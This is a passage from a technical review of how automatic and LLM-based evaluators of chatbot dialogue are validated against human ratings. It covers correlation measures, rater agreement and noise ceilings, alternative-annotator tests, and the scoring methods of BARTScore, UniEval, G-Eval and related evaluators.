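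The third criterion is *sensitivity to score granularity*, the number of different values a score can take. For example, the average of three ratings from 1 to 5 has 13 possible values. Gao and colleagues averaged between one and ten ratings from the same LLM judge to make its scores gradually finer. They expected its correlation with people to rise at least until its scores were as fine as the human ones. The correlation did rise with six of the twelve measures, but it hardly moved with the other six, which use system averages or Kendall's coefficient. Since they expected a rise, low sensitivity is not a merit here. The lack of movement is hardly surprising for system averages, since averaging over a hundred or more texts already produces fine scores.

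The twelve sets of dialogue ratings all come from the USR paper. They cover six aspects of single responses in Topical-Chat and in PersonaChat, where speakers have assigned personalities. Averaged over these twelve sets alone, the published results still give pooled Pearson the greatest discriminative power, with an average *p*-value of 0.153. But it no longer leads in consistency, where it scores 0.69, the same as within-context Pearson and slightly below pooled Spearman at 0.70. Its consistency falls to −0.08 for ratings of whether PersonaChat responses use the facts provided, so the two halves produced unrelated rankings.

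The dialogue sets support the warning about system-level Spearman correlations. For overall quality on Topical-Chat, where USR achieved its 1.0, the consistency of system-level Spearman is only 0.09, against 0.83 for pooled Pearson. The low figure is probably due to how much depends on the order of four almost equally good versions of one model. System averages would be a steadier basis for comparison with dozens of chatbots of clearly different quality.

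The data includes no ratings of whole conversations, and the granularity experiments used only summaries, translations and simulated scores. The first two criteria also don't test whether a measure suits its purpose. For example, the pooled Pearson correlation is 0.86 for the invented judge that reverses the order of every chatbot's responses. Pooled Pearson is a sensible default for comparing evaluators in general, but a developer who wants to choose between replies still needs to check agreement within each context.

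### What a dialogue-level correlation on FED is computed over

*X-EVAL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports an average dialogue-level Spearman correlation of 0.485 between its evaluator and the human ratings in FED. This is the mean of the correlations for six aspects, such as topic depth and likeability. For each aspect, every conversation contributes the evaluator's score and the average human rating, which gives about 125 pairs (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020, count 124 conversations in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*). "Dialogue-level" here means that people rated whole conversations, and each correlation is pooled across all conversations. The pairs could not be grouped by context, because each conversation took its own course and no two systems produced the same one.

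The conversations come from two chatbots, Mitsuku and Meena, and from pairs of people, and pooling them can substantially raise a judge's correlation with human ratings. Raters gave Mitsuku's conversations an average of 3.10 out of 5 for overall quality, Meena's 4.11 and the human ones 4.60. Assuming that ratings of conversations from the same source have a standard deviation of 0.8, a judge that only recognised the source and gave every conversation that source's average would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.62 with people. For single responses, the averages are much closer, at 3.81, 4.19 and 3.85, and the same method would yield only about 0.21. This may partly explain why FED's own metric did better on overall quality at dialogue level (0.443) than at turn level (0.209) in its developers' tests.

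Despite such results, whole conversations are generally harder to score because there is more text to take into account. Yeh and colleagues found that the correlations of many evaluators fell as the conversation before a response grew longer. Evaluators built for single responses also often miss qualities such as consistency, which can depend on remarks many turns apart. In their FineD-Eval paper, Zhang and colleagues found that every dialogue-level evaluator they tested beat the turn-level ones on FED's conversations, and *DynaEval* (2021) also concluded that scoring turns may not be enough. In the X-EVAL comparison, UniEval, a 2022 evaluator, averages 0.215 on the turn-level aspects but only 0.030 on the dialogue-level ones.

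Good responses don't necessarily make a good conversation. In FED, people rated Meena's individual responses above those of the human speakers but preferred the human conversations as a whole. *What is wrong with you?* (2022) compared the two kinds of rating on conversations from a 2020 chatbot competition. The average of people's turn ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 and a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the overall ratings of the same conversations. Different crowdworkers gave the two sets of ratings, so disagreement between people partly explains why the correlations aren't higher. Still, a judge that matched every turn rating exactly and averaged them would get the same correlations with the overall ratings.

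Rating whole conversations also yields fewer data points than rating single responses, for the same amount of reading. In FED, each conversation has three rated responses but only one rating of the whole conversation per aspect. A correlation of 0.50 on 125 conversations has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.62. With 375 responses, the interval would narrow to between 0.42 and 0.57 if the responses were independent. In practice it is somewhat wider, because responses from the same conversation tend to have similar strengths and faults.

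## Human ratings as the standard, and how far people agree

The argument that models can replace human raters because their ratings correlate with human ones is based on the premise that averaged human ratings measure quality. Most meta-evaluations of dialogue take these human ratings from a few public datasets, which differ in who gave the ratings, what they rated and how much the raters agreed.

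### The main sets of ratings

For FED, Mehri and Eskenazi used conversations released by the developers of the chatbot Meena. Some were between two people, one of whom played the part of the system. Five crowdworkers rated each conversation without knowing which system took part. They first rated three of the system's responses on eight aspects and overall, then the whole conversation on ten other aspects and overall. For most aspects they could answer "no", "somewhat", "yes" or "not applicable". Understandability and consistency had no "somewhat" option, and the overall ratings ran from 1 to 5.

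Published counts of FED's conversations differ. Mehri and Eskenazi describe 124 (40 with Meena, 44 with Mitsuku and 40 between people), while Zhang and colleagues count 125 in their FineD-Eval paper, with 41 between people. The released data supports the higher figure, because *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) lists 16,863 individual ratings of single responses, and 124 conversations could have produced at most 16,740.

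Mehri and Eskenazi's USR ratings cover 60 contexts from each of two collections of human conversations, Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. Each Topical-Chat context has six responses, including the original human reply, and each PersonaChat context has five, three from models and two from people. That makes 360 and 300 responses, but Yeh and colleagues list only 300 and 240, which is consistent with setting aside the original human reply as a reference. Six dialogue researchers did the rating, with three rating each response. Before they began, they rated five contexts as a trial, discussed the results and revised the instructions.

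Two more sets come from the Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of research competitions. For the tenth edition, the organisers took 500 contexts from each of the same two collections. They gathered responses from eight systems, ranging from simple neural networks to GPT-3, and added human replies and randomly chosen remarks. Four people rated each response for appropriateness, language, relevance and content.

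The eleventh edition added conversations with ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and BlenderBot 3, which are newer than the chatbots in the other sets but now old. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test set of 4,839 responses and 277 conversations in English, Chinese and Spanish. Raters scored responses on four aspects and conversations on another four. Only three of the conversations are in Spanish, so the winning entry's correlation of 0.81 on them means very little.

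| Set | Items rated | Raters per item | Scale | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FED, responses | 375 | 5 | Mostly three options; overall 1–5 | 0.52–0.82, rater with mean |
| FED, conversations | 125 | 5 | Mostly three options; overall 1–5 | 0.56–0.84, rater with mean |
| USR, Topical-Chat | 360 | 3 | 0–1 or 1–3; overall 1–5 | 0.49–0.72, rater with rater |
| USR, PersonaChat | 300 | 3 | 0–1 or 1–3; overall 1–5 | 0.30–0.81, rater with rater |
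| DSTC10 | 9,500 | 4 | 1–5 | 0.69, Krippendorff's alpha |

The DSTC11 organisers report that six professional annotators of the Chinese conversations had an average correlation of 0.79 for adequacy and 0.67 for fluency.

### How researchers measure agreement

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable. For USR, Mehri and Eskenazi calculated the correlation between each pair of raters and averaged the results. For FED, they correlated each rating with the mean rating of the same item. The second method gives higher figures, because a mean contains less random error than one person's rating.

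It also matters whether the mean includes the rater's own rating. The text of the FED paper implies that it does, and the caption of the table implies that it does not. If it does, and *r* is the correlation between two raters, a rater's correlation with the mean of *n* ratings is

√[(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*]

If five people rated at random, each person's ratings would still have a correlation of about 0.45 with the mean of all five, because that mean includes their own rating. FED reports an agreement of 0.52 for the understandability of responses. This implies a correlation between two raters of about 0.09 if the mean includes the rater's own rating, and about 0.38 if it doesn't.

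FED's agreement is probably also too high because Mehri and Eskenazi removed the rating furthest from the mean if its distance was more than half the standard deviation of the five ratings. Unless all five ratings are equal, the furthest is always at least 0.89 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule removed a rating whenever the raters were not unanimous. For example, it turned four answers of "yes" and one of "somewhat" into perfect agreement.

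*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement within items with the disagreement to expect by chance:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

For numerical ratings, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the set. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It allows for missing ratings and any number of raters. Unlike a correlation, it falls when raters use the scale differently. If one person rates four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, their correlation is 1. But *D*ₒ is 1 and *D*ₑ is 24/7, so alpha is 0.71.

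Agreement depends heavily on whom researchers recruit and which ratings they keep. In *What is wrong with you?*, three crowdworkers rated each chatbot response in 119 conversations on a scale from 0 to 2, and alpha was only 0.31. The DSTC11 organisers used a selected pool of workers for their English conversations, and report that agreement was "near random" without it. The DSTC10 figure of 0.69 was also calculated after filtering. Deleting dissenting ratings mainly raises the agreement figure, while choosing workers who agree with an expert can improve the ratings themselves.

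Agreement also depends on which responses are rated. In PersonaChat, the correlation between raters on whether a response was understandable was 0.30, the lowest in either USR set. Raters found at least 92% of every system's responses understandable, which left little variation to agree about. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that raters had trouble understanding different responses because their knowledge differed. For example, only some may have known that "cod" can stand for the video game *Call of Duty*. In DSTC10, by contrast, each context came with a random remark, which is easy to recognise as a bad response.

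### The ceiling that noisy ratings put on a judge

Suppose the average human rating of an item is *h* = *t* + *e*, where *t* is the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give and *e* is the error from asking only a few. The *reliability* of the ratings, *R*ₕ, is the share of their variance that comes from *t*. Similarly, a judge's score is *s* = *u* + *f*, where *u* is its average over unlimited runs and *f* is the variation between runs. The reliability of the judge's scores, *R*ₛ, is the share of their variance that comes from *u*.

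If the errors are unrelated to each other and to *t* and *u*, they add nothing on average to the covariance of *h* and *s*. They do increase the standard deviations, by which the correlation formula divides. The result is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*ₕ × *R*ₛ)

where the true correlation is the one between *t* and *u*. A perfect judge has a true correlation of 1 and no variation between runs, so its observed correlation is √*R*ₕ. With a human reliability of 0.5, even a perfect judge reaches only about 0.71. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent meaning, uses the same formula and calls the result the noise ceiling. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates a version for ratings that are noisier for some items than for others.

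Averaging more raters raises the ceiling. If one rater has reliability *R*₁, which is the expected correlation between two such raters, the mean of *k* raters has reliability

*R*ₖ = *kR*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Three raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.3 have a joint reliability of 0.9 / 1.6, or 0.56, and the ceiling is 0.75. The next table gives the ceiling for other cases.

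| Single-rater reliability | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

One threshold for trusting a judge, such as a correlation with people above 0.8, cannot suit every aspect, as the USR ratings show. Applying the formulas to the published agreement gives ceilings from 0.75 to 0.96 for the six aspects in the two sets. The ceiling for understandability in PersonaChat is 0.75, so no judge could be expected to reach 0.8 there. On interestingness in the same set, a judge would need a true correlation of 0.96 to reach 0.8, but on the use of knowledge, 0.83 would be enough.

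Noise in human ratings does little to explain most low correlations, however. The USR evaluator's correlation with people on Topical-Chat was 0.42, and the ceiling for overall quality there is about 0.94. Dividing the first figure by the second to correct for noise gives a correlation of only about 0.45. Correlations can stay low after correction even when ratings are much noisier. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and single ratings had a reliability of just 0.14. Correcting for this raised a model's correlation from 0.26 to about 0.36.

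The ceiling accounts only for random error, so a preference that all raters share counts as part of the true score. If people and the judge both overrate long responses, the ratings will look reliable and the judge will look accurate. The ceiling also depends on which items are rated. Suppose the rating error has a variance of 1. If the true scores of a mixed group of chatbots also have a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.71. If the true scores of a group of similarly good chatbots have a variance of 0.25, the reliability is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.45, even if the raters are just as careful.

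A good judge can correlate with human ratings more strongly than raters correlate with each other, although *DynaEval* treats FED's agreement figures as an upper bound for evaluators. A rater's errors lower that rater's correlation with other people, and a good judge need not make such errors. When single-rater reliability is 0.3, a rater has a correlation of 0.30 with one other rater and 0.37 with the mean of two others. A perfect judge has a correlation of 0.75 with the mean of all three.

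### Agreeing as well as another person does

Another way to assess a judge is to check whether it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. This standard can be much lower than the ceiling. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) compares an automatic scorer of language learners' speech with the consensus of 80 trained raters. The ceiling for fluency is 0.99 because averaging 80 ratings removes nearly all the noise, but one trained rater's correlation with the consensus is 0.62. A scorer that reached 0.7 would therefore beat a typical rater but remain far below the ceiling.

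A judge's agreement with people must be compared with people's agreement with each other on the same measure. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) uses separate symbols for the correlation between two people, between the judge and one person, and between the judge and the average of people's ratings. Mixing these up favours the judge. Suppose a judge is exactly as noisy as a human rater with a reliability of 0.3. Its correlation with one person is 0.30, the same as between two people, but its correlation with the mean of three people's ratings is 0.41. Comparing 0.41 with 0.30 would make the judge look better than a person.

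In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison using chatbots that are supposed to follow a fixed procedure, such as the steps for booking a hotel. They had two language models play the chatbot and the user, then generated versions of the conversations in which an added instruction made the chatbot depart from the procedure at a chosen turn. Thirty volunteers rated how well the chatbot followed the steps, from 0 to 100, and marked where the fault began.

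To choose a judge, the researchers compared 13 combinations of model and prompt on three kinds of task. They excluded the model that had written the conversations, although it did best, because it would have been checking its own work. They then tested the chosen judge, Qwen3.6-35B, on 25 conversations from two other tasks, where several people had judged each conversation.

| Question | Judge with a person (alpha) | Person with a person (alpha) |
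|---|---|---|
| How well the chatbot follows the steps | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Where the fault begins | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The judge did better than another person on the rating and slightly worse on where the fault begins, but 25 conversations are too few to support firm conclusions about either difference. Across the whole study, agreement between people on the rating was 0.66, so the 0.48 may partly reflect which conversations ended up in the test. Burdisso and colleagues conclude only that the judge is within the range of human agreement. They also checked the people and the judge against the turn where they had inserted the instruction. Over the whole study, people who recognised the fault placed its start within one turn of this point 77% of the time, compared with 82% for the judge.

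Zhang and Traum make a stronger claim on less evidence in their March 2026 study of personalised dialogue. They concluded from Williams tests that agreement between people and either OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1 was statistically indistinguishable from agreement between people. The study used 40 chatbot responses from 20 conversations in which one speaker had an assigned personality, and one of the two human annotators was an author.

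One of the paper's comparisons contradicts this. The two annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.555, while the second annotator's correlation with DeepSeek-R1 was significantly lower, at 0.309 (*p* = 0.035). The other three comparisons between a model and a person found no significant difference, but this does not prove equivalence. For example, the first annotator's correlation with o1 was 0.487, compared with 0.555 with the other person. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for that difference of about −0.14 to 0.27, so o1 might agree with this annotator slightly better than the other person does, or much worse.

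To show that a judge is good enough, researchers have to decide in advance how much worse than a person it may be, then test whether it stays within that margin. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to do this with at least three annotators and roughly 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, measure how close the judge's rating is to the remaining annotators' ratings, and how close the excluded annotator's rating is.
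2. Calculate how often the judge is at least as close as the excluded person, and how often the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share exceeds the person's share minus a margin, which allows for the higher cost of human ratings. They suggest a margin of 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

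For example, suppose three people rate the remark about flour and water 1, 2 and 3 for interestingness, and the judge gives it a 2. If we exclude the person who chose 3, the judge's rating is closer than that person's to the other two ratings, so the judge wins on this item.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, none of them passed the test on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations, or on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice on 68% of MT-Bench items but did not win against any of the three experts.

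The test can also favour a judge whose ratings correlate poorly with people's. On SummEval, GPT-4o had a Pearson correlation of 0.54 with human ratings and was at least as close as the excluded expert 48% of the time. For a small Mistral model, the figures were 0.12 and 62%. Calderon and colleagues say this happens partly because some scores are much more common than others. A judge that usually gives the most common score will often be close to people even if it cannot tell good summaries from bad ones.

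The method also requires the same people to rate all the items, which is rare with crowdworkers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its test repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the test shows that the replacement increases disagreement, measured as 1 − *α*, by less than 10%. For example, if alpha between people is 0.5, it must fall by less than 0.05. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 35% passed with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each.

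On DICES-350, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, agreement between people, measured by alpha, was only 0.20. Replacing one person's rating with a model's lowered alpha for ten of the eleven models. Omar and colleagues recommend not using the test when alpha between people is below 0.2, because the loss it permits grows as agreement falls. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass the test once alpha between people was below 0.1.

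### Whether averaging erases legitimate disagreement

Raters can differ in taste, but the discussion above treats all their differences as error. If two people rate a joke 1 and two rate it 5, the average is 3, the same as if all four had found it mediocre. Mehri and Eskenazi found signs of differences in taste even among dialogue researchers with detailed instructions. When they modelled how each annotator's overall ratings depended on the separate aspects, one annotator gave most weight to naturalness and another cared more about the use of knowledge. They concluded that people define good dialogue differently. A judge could therefore match the average ratings as closely as the noise ceiling allows without representing any actual person's opinion.

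Researchers can make agreement more likely by defining an aspect more precisely. For example, the USR instructions defined "interesting" rigidly so that a rater's feelings about football would not affect the score. However, the ratings then measure something narrower than whether users will be interested.

Omar and colleagues reply that it depends on the purpose. Training or comparing models usually requires one target per item, and in that case the opinion that raters share is what matters. This argument is convincing for a developer who must release one chatbot to everybody, but less so for safety ratings, where the few raters who object to a response may be the people it harms.

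Comparing the judge with individual annotators does not solve the problem either. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical ratings, a judge that always gives the annotators' average is optimal under their measure. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated.

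When disagreement matters in a study, they suggest running the test separately for each group, or using a stricter version that also fails a model for making the ratings too uniform. Testing by group requires at least three ratings of every item from each group, so even two groups would need six ratings per item. FED has at most five and the USR sets have three.

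## How evaluators produce their scores, from BARTScore to G-Eval

An evaluator may score a response by the probability a language model assigns to it, by the probability of the answer "yes" to a question about it, or by asking a model for a rating. The best-known evaluators of each kind date from 2021 to 2023. The earliest, BARTScore and DynaEval, have no way to specify which aspect to rate, while the later ones let users add an aspect by describing it.

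### The probability of a response

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, based on the text so far. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, used these probabilities to score text from other systems. They assumed that a good text is one that a capable model would be likely to generate from the same input. Their model, BART, reads an input text *x* and generates an output *y* one token at a time. For an output of *m* tokens,

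BARTScore = *w*₁ log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + *w*₂ log *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) + … + *w*ₘ log *p*(*y*ₘ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁, *x*)

Each *p* is the probability of a token given the input and the tokens before it. Yuan and colleagues gave all tokens the same weight *w*, because the other schemes they tried, such as ignoring very common words, did no better. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes the score as an average, so each weight is 1/*m*. A plain sum would favour short texts, because the logarithm of a probability is never above 0, so an extra token can't raise the total.

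To score a chatbot's response, we can use the conversation as the input and the response as the output. Suppose the user in the bread conversation has just said that the cake sank, and BART gives these probabilities to the words of two possible replies (the numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token):

| Reply | Probability of each word | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| "What a shame" | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | −1.30 |
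| "Was the oven door open" | 0.05, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | −1.70 |

"What a shame" scores higher than the question about the oven because its words are easier to predict, although the question is more helpful. This kind of score is higher for fluent, expected text, so it works better for rating naturalness than interestingness.

Users of BARTScore can choose which text is the input and which is the output, but not which aspect to score. For example, the probability of a summary given a reference measures whether the summary contains anything the reference does not support, and the probability of the reference given the summary measures whether the summary covers everything in the reference. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore used the same BARTScore for the coherence, consistency and fluency of summaries. Its Spearman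 correlations with people's ratings were 0.448, 0.382 and 0.356 respectively, so a score can correlate moderately with several aspects without measuring any of them separately.

The basic version of BARTScore needs no training beyond BART's own. Yuan and colleagues also tried versions trained further on news summaries and paraphrases, and versions with added phrases such as "in other words". The best of these beat earlier evaluators in 16 of 22 tests, but the tests covered translation, summarization and turning data into sentences, not ratings of conversations.

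*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) keeps BARTScore's formula and adds an instruction that names the aspect. To score a summary's fluency, it calculates how probable a language model finds that summary when the prompt requests a "fluent and grammatical summary" of the article. To score coherence, the prompt requests a coherent summary instead. The paper tests 19 models, from 80 million to 175 billion parameters, without training any of them for the task.

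Naming the aspect improved GPTScore's agreement with people only a little. Fu and colleagues tested it with and without an instruction naming the aspect, which was the model's only information about what it was scoring. On one set of rated summaries, adding the instruction raised the average correlation across GPTScore's versions from 0.380 to 0.402 for coherence and from 0.358 to 0.372 for fluency.

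For dialogue, GPTScore uses the probability of the answer "Yes" to a question about the conversation, rather than the probability of the response. The prompt contains the conversation and a question, such as whether the AI's responses are interesting, with "Yes" and "No" as the options, and it ends with the answer "Yes". The questions don't always suit this method well. They ask about the AI's "responses" in general even for ratings of single responses, and the one for specificity asks whether the responses are "generic or specific", which neither "yes" nor "no" clearly answers.

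### Training on damaged text

Training an evaluator requires examples of good and bad text, and human ratings are expensive. DynaEval and UniEval avoid this expense by using human-written text as the good examples and automatically damaging it to create the bad ones.

*DynaEval* scores a whole conversation in four steps:

1. A language model called RoBERTa converts each message into a vector (a list of numbers), and another network adjusts each vector to reflect the messages before and after it.
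2. The messages become the nodes of a graph, with links between messages that are close together. There are nine types of link. Eight depend on who wrote each of the two messages and which came first, and the ninth links a message to itself.
3. In two rounds, each message's vector takes in information from the messages linked to it. In the first round, more relevant messages have more weight.
4. The network averages the vectors and converts the result into one score.

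Its developers trained it on pairs that consist of a real conversation between people and a damaged copy. They made the copies either by replacing one message with a message from another conversation or by shuffling the messages of one speaker. They did not shuffle both speakers' messages because that would have been too easy to detect. If *s* is the score of the real conversation and *s*′ that of the copy, the training process tries to reduce

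loss = max(0, 1 − (*s* − *s*′))

With scores of 1.4 and 0.9, for example, the loss is 0.5. It reaches 0 once the real conversation scores at least one point higher.

DynaEval learns from damaged conversations to detect messages that are out of place. It receives no aspect name, so it gives a conversation the same score whether people are rating its coherence or the chatbot's likeability. To target a new aspect, developers would have to damage the training conversations in a new way and retrain the network.

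UniEval, the evaluator that Zhong and colleagues introduced in their 2022 paper, does receive the name of the aspect. It is a version of the language model T5 that answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text "is a coherent summary to the document". The score compares the probabilities of the two answers:

score = *P*(Yes) / (*P*(Yes) + *P*(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. This score is easier to interpret than a BARTScore, which has no lower limit. One summary in the UniEval paper has a BARTScore of −5.45, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.4% per token.

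UniEval divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which can change the order of two responses. Suppose that "Yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.1 for one response, and that they are 0.4 and 0.5 for another. UniEval's formula gives 0.75 and 0.44, so the first response ranks higher. The second would rank higher if the score were just the probability of "Yes", as GPTScore's dialogue prompts imply. The two methods agree when a model puts nearly all of its probability on "Yes" and "No".

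Zhong and colleagues first trained UniEval on about 185,000 yes-or-no questions from existing language tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one statement follows from another. They then trained it on 30,000 examples they had created for each aspect, half of them good and half damaged. To make a summary less fluent, for example, they repeated, deleted or shuffled some of its words. To make it less coherent, they replaced a sentence with one from a similar summary. They acknowledge that some labels are wrong, because a text can remain fluent after losing a few words.

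For dialogue, UniEval was trained on coherence, naturalness, groundedness and engagingness, one after another, with some earlier examples mixed in at each step so that it would not lose what it had learned. Without the general questions in the first stage of training, its average Spearman correlation on Topical-Chat fell from 0.577 to 0.513.

UniEval can score a new aspect if the user changes the question, and Zhong and colleagues tried this with understandability. Its engagingness score is the sum of the scores of a response's sentences, which is not apparent from the question. Three mediocre sentences with 0.5 each get 1.5, while one excellent sentence can get at most 1. UniEval therefore tends to rate longer responses as more engaging, regardless of their content.

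### Asking a model for a rating

In *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), a large language model fills in a rating form, much as a crowdworker would. The prompt introduces the task and defines the aspect to be rated. For engagingness in dialogue, a score of 1 means generic and dull, 2 means somewhat interesting, and 3 means very interesting or containing an interesting fact. The model also receives the conversation, the response and a fact that the response is supposed to use.

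The prompt also contains a list of evaluation steps, which a model wrote in advance from the task and the criteria alone. For engagingness, the steps are to read everything carefully, rate the response from 1 to 3 and briefly explain the rating. Liu, Iter and colleagues call this list a "chain of thought", but the instructions are the same for every response and include no reasoning about any particular one. The form at the end of the prompt specifies "scores ONLY", which contradicts the step of explaining the rating.

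They noticed two problems with the ratings. Models nearly always gave whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, and one number, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, was often far more common than the others. Many items therefore tied. To obtain finer scores, G-Eval multiplies each possible rating *s*ᵢ by the probability *p*(*s*ᵢ) that the model gives it, and adds the results:

score = *p*(*s*₁) × *s*₁ + *p*(*s*₂) × *s*₂ + … + *p*(*s*ₙ) × *s*ₙ

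Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5. The score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. If the probabilities for another response are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, its score is 4.3. Without the weighting, the responses would tie at 4, the most probable rating for both. The weighted score ranks the second response higher because the model gave more probability to a 5.

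The weighted score still loses some information, because a response equally likely to get a 3 or a 5 scores 4, the same as a response certain to get a 4.

G-Eval with GPT-3.5 could use the model's probabilities directly, but OpenAI's interface did not provide them for GPT-4. Liu, Iter and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rate each item 20 times, with settings that made its answers vary according to their probabilities, and used the share of each rating as an estimate of its probability. If 4 of the 20 ratings are 3s, 10 are 4s and 6 are 5s, the estimated score is again 4.1.

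Twenty ratings are enough to break many ties, but not to measure small differences reliably. In our example, the standard error of the first response's estimated score is about 0.16. With 20 ratings of each response, the one with a true score of 4.3 would get a lower estimated score than the one with a true score of 4.1 about one time in seven.

Liu, Iter and colleagues tested the parts of G-Eval on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. The next table shows GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with human ratings across four aspects, calculated from the published figure for each. The averages printed in the paper differ slightly (0.514 for the full method).

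| Version of G-Eval with GPT-4 | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.536 |
| Without probability weighting | 0.519 |
| Without evaluation steps | 0.520 |
| Only a request for a rating from 1 to 5 | 0.465 |

The weighting and the steps each made little difference for GPT-4, which did fairly well with just a short request. Weighting helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its average from 0.347 to 0.409. These tests used summaries, so it is uncertain how much each part contributes when G-Eval scores dialogue.

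G-Eval also needs a separate prompt for each aspect. With 20 ratings per prompt, scoring one response on four aspects takes 80 ratings. *LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) reduced this to a single output. Its prompt contains the conversation, the response and a list of aspects with the permitted range of scores. The model returns a score for every aspect, for example 3.0 for appropriateness, 2.5 for content, 4.0 for grammar and 2.0 for relevance. Users can add an aspect by putting its name in the list. They can also include a reference answer, although this did not improve the average correlation with the DSTC10 ratings.

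Scoring several aspects in one prompt is more efficient, but because language models generate text in order, the score for relevance can depend on the scores for appropriateness, content and grammar that the model has just written. G-Eval avoids this particular influence by using a separate prompt for each aspect.

LLM-Eval uses the scores the model writes, without weighting them. Lin and Chen allowed either scores from 0 to 5 with one decimal place or whole numbers from 0 to 100. They mainly used Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and had it choose the most probable token at each step. When they let it choose more randomly, the average correlation on two of the DSTC10 sets fell from 0.384 to 0.328. We would expect this if random variation between runs adds noise to the scores.

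In later evaluators, prompts often require an explanation before the score. In *G-VEval* (2024), which scores image and video captions, GPT-4o gives detailed reasons and then a score from 0 to 100. Prompt-based evaluators in 2025 and 2026 still use written criteria and a numerical range, but the model may also revise the criteria. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), the model rewrites the scoring instructions in response to a user's comments and then rescores all the items.

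### Training and new aspects

| Evaluator | What the score is | Training as an evaluator | New aspect by a change of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Average log-probability of the text | None in the basic version | No |
| DynaEval | Output of a graph network | Synthetic examples | No |
| UniEval | Probability of "Yes" relative to "No" | Synthetic examples, after general yes-or-no questions | Yes |
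| GPTScore | Log-probability of the text or, for dialogue, of "Yes" | None | Yes |
| G-Eval | Average of possible ratings, weighted by probability | None | Yes |
| LLM-Eval | Ratings as the model writes them | None | Yes |

None of the six evaluators was trained on human ratings of the aspects it scores. For GPTScore, G-Eval and LLM-Eval, however, this refers only to training as an evaluator. For example, OpenAI had already used human feedback to train text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 in G-Eval, so the model had learned something about which responses people like.

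A "yes" in the last column means that the evaluator will return a score for the new aspect, not that the score matches people's ratings.

### The comparison on Topical-Chat

In their 2023 paper on X-Eval, Liu, Shen and colleagues compare several of these evaluators on the Topical-Chat ratings. X-Eval is a 780-million-parameter version of Flan-T5, a relative of T5. Unlike the six evaluators above, it was trained on human ratings, including ratings of the aspects compared here, but not of these responses. ROUGE-L, the simplest method here, measures the longest sequence of words, allowing for gaps, that a response shares with a reference.

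| Evaluator | Average Spearman | Average Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.244 | 0.243 |
| BERTScore | 0.273 | 0.262 |
| USR | 0.403 | 0.358 |
| UniEval | 0.535 | 0.501 |
| G-Eval (GPT-3.5) | 0.585 | 0.574 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4) | 0.588 | 0.575 |
| X-Eval | 0.605 | 0.540 |

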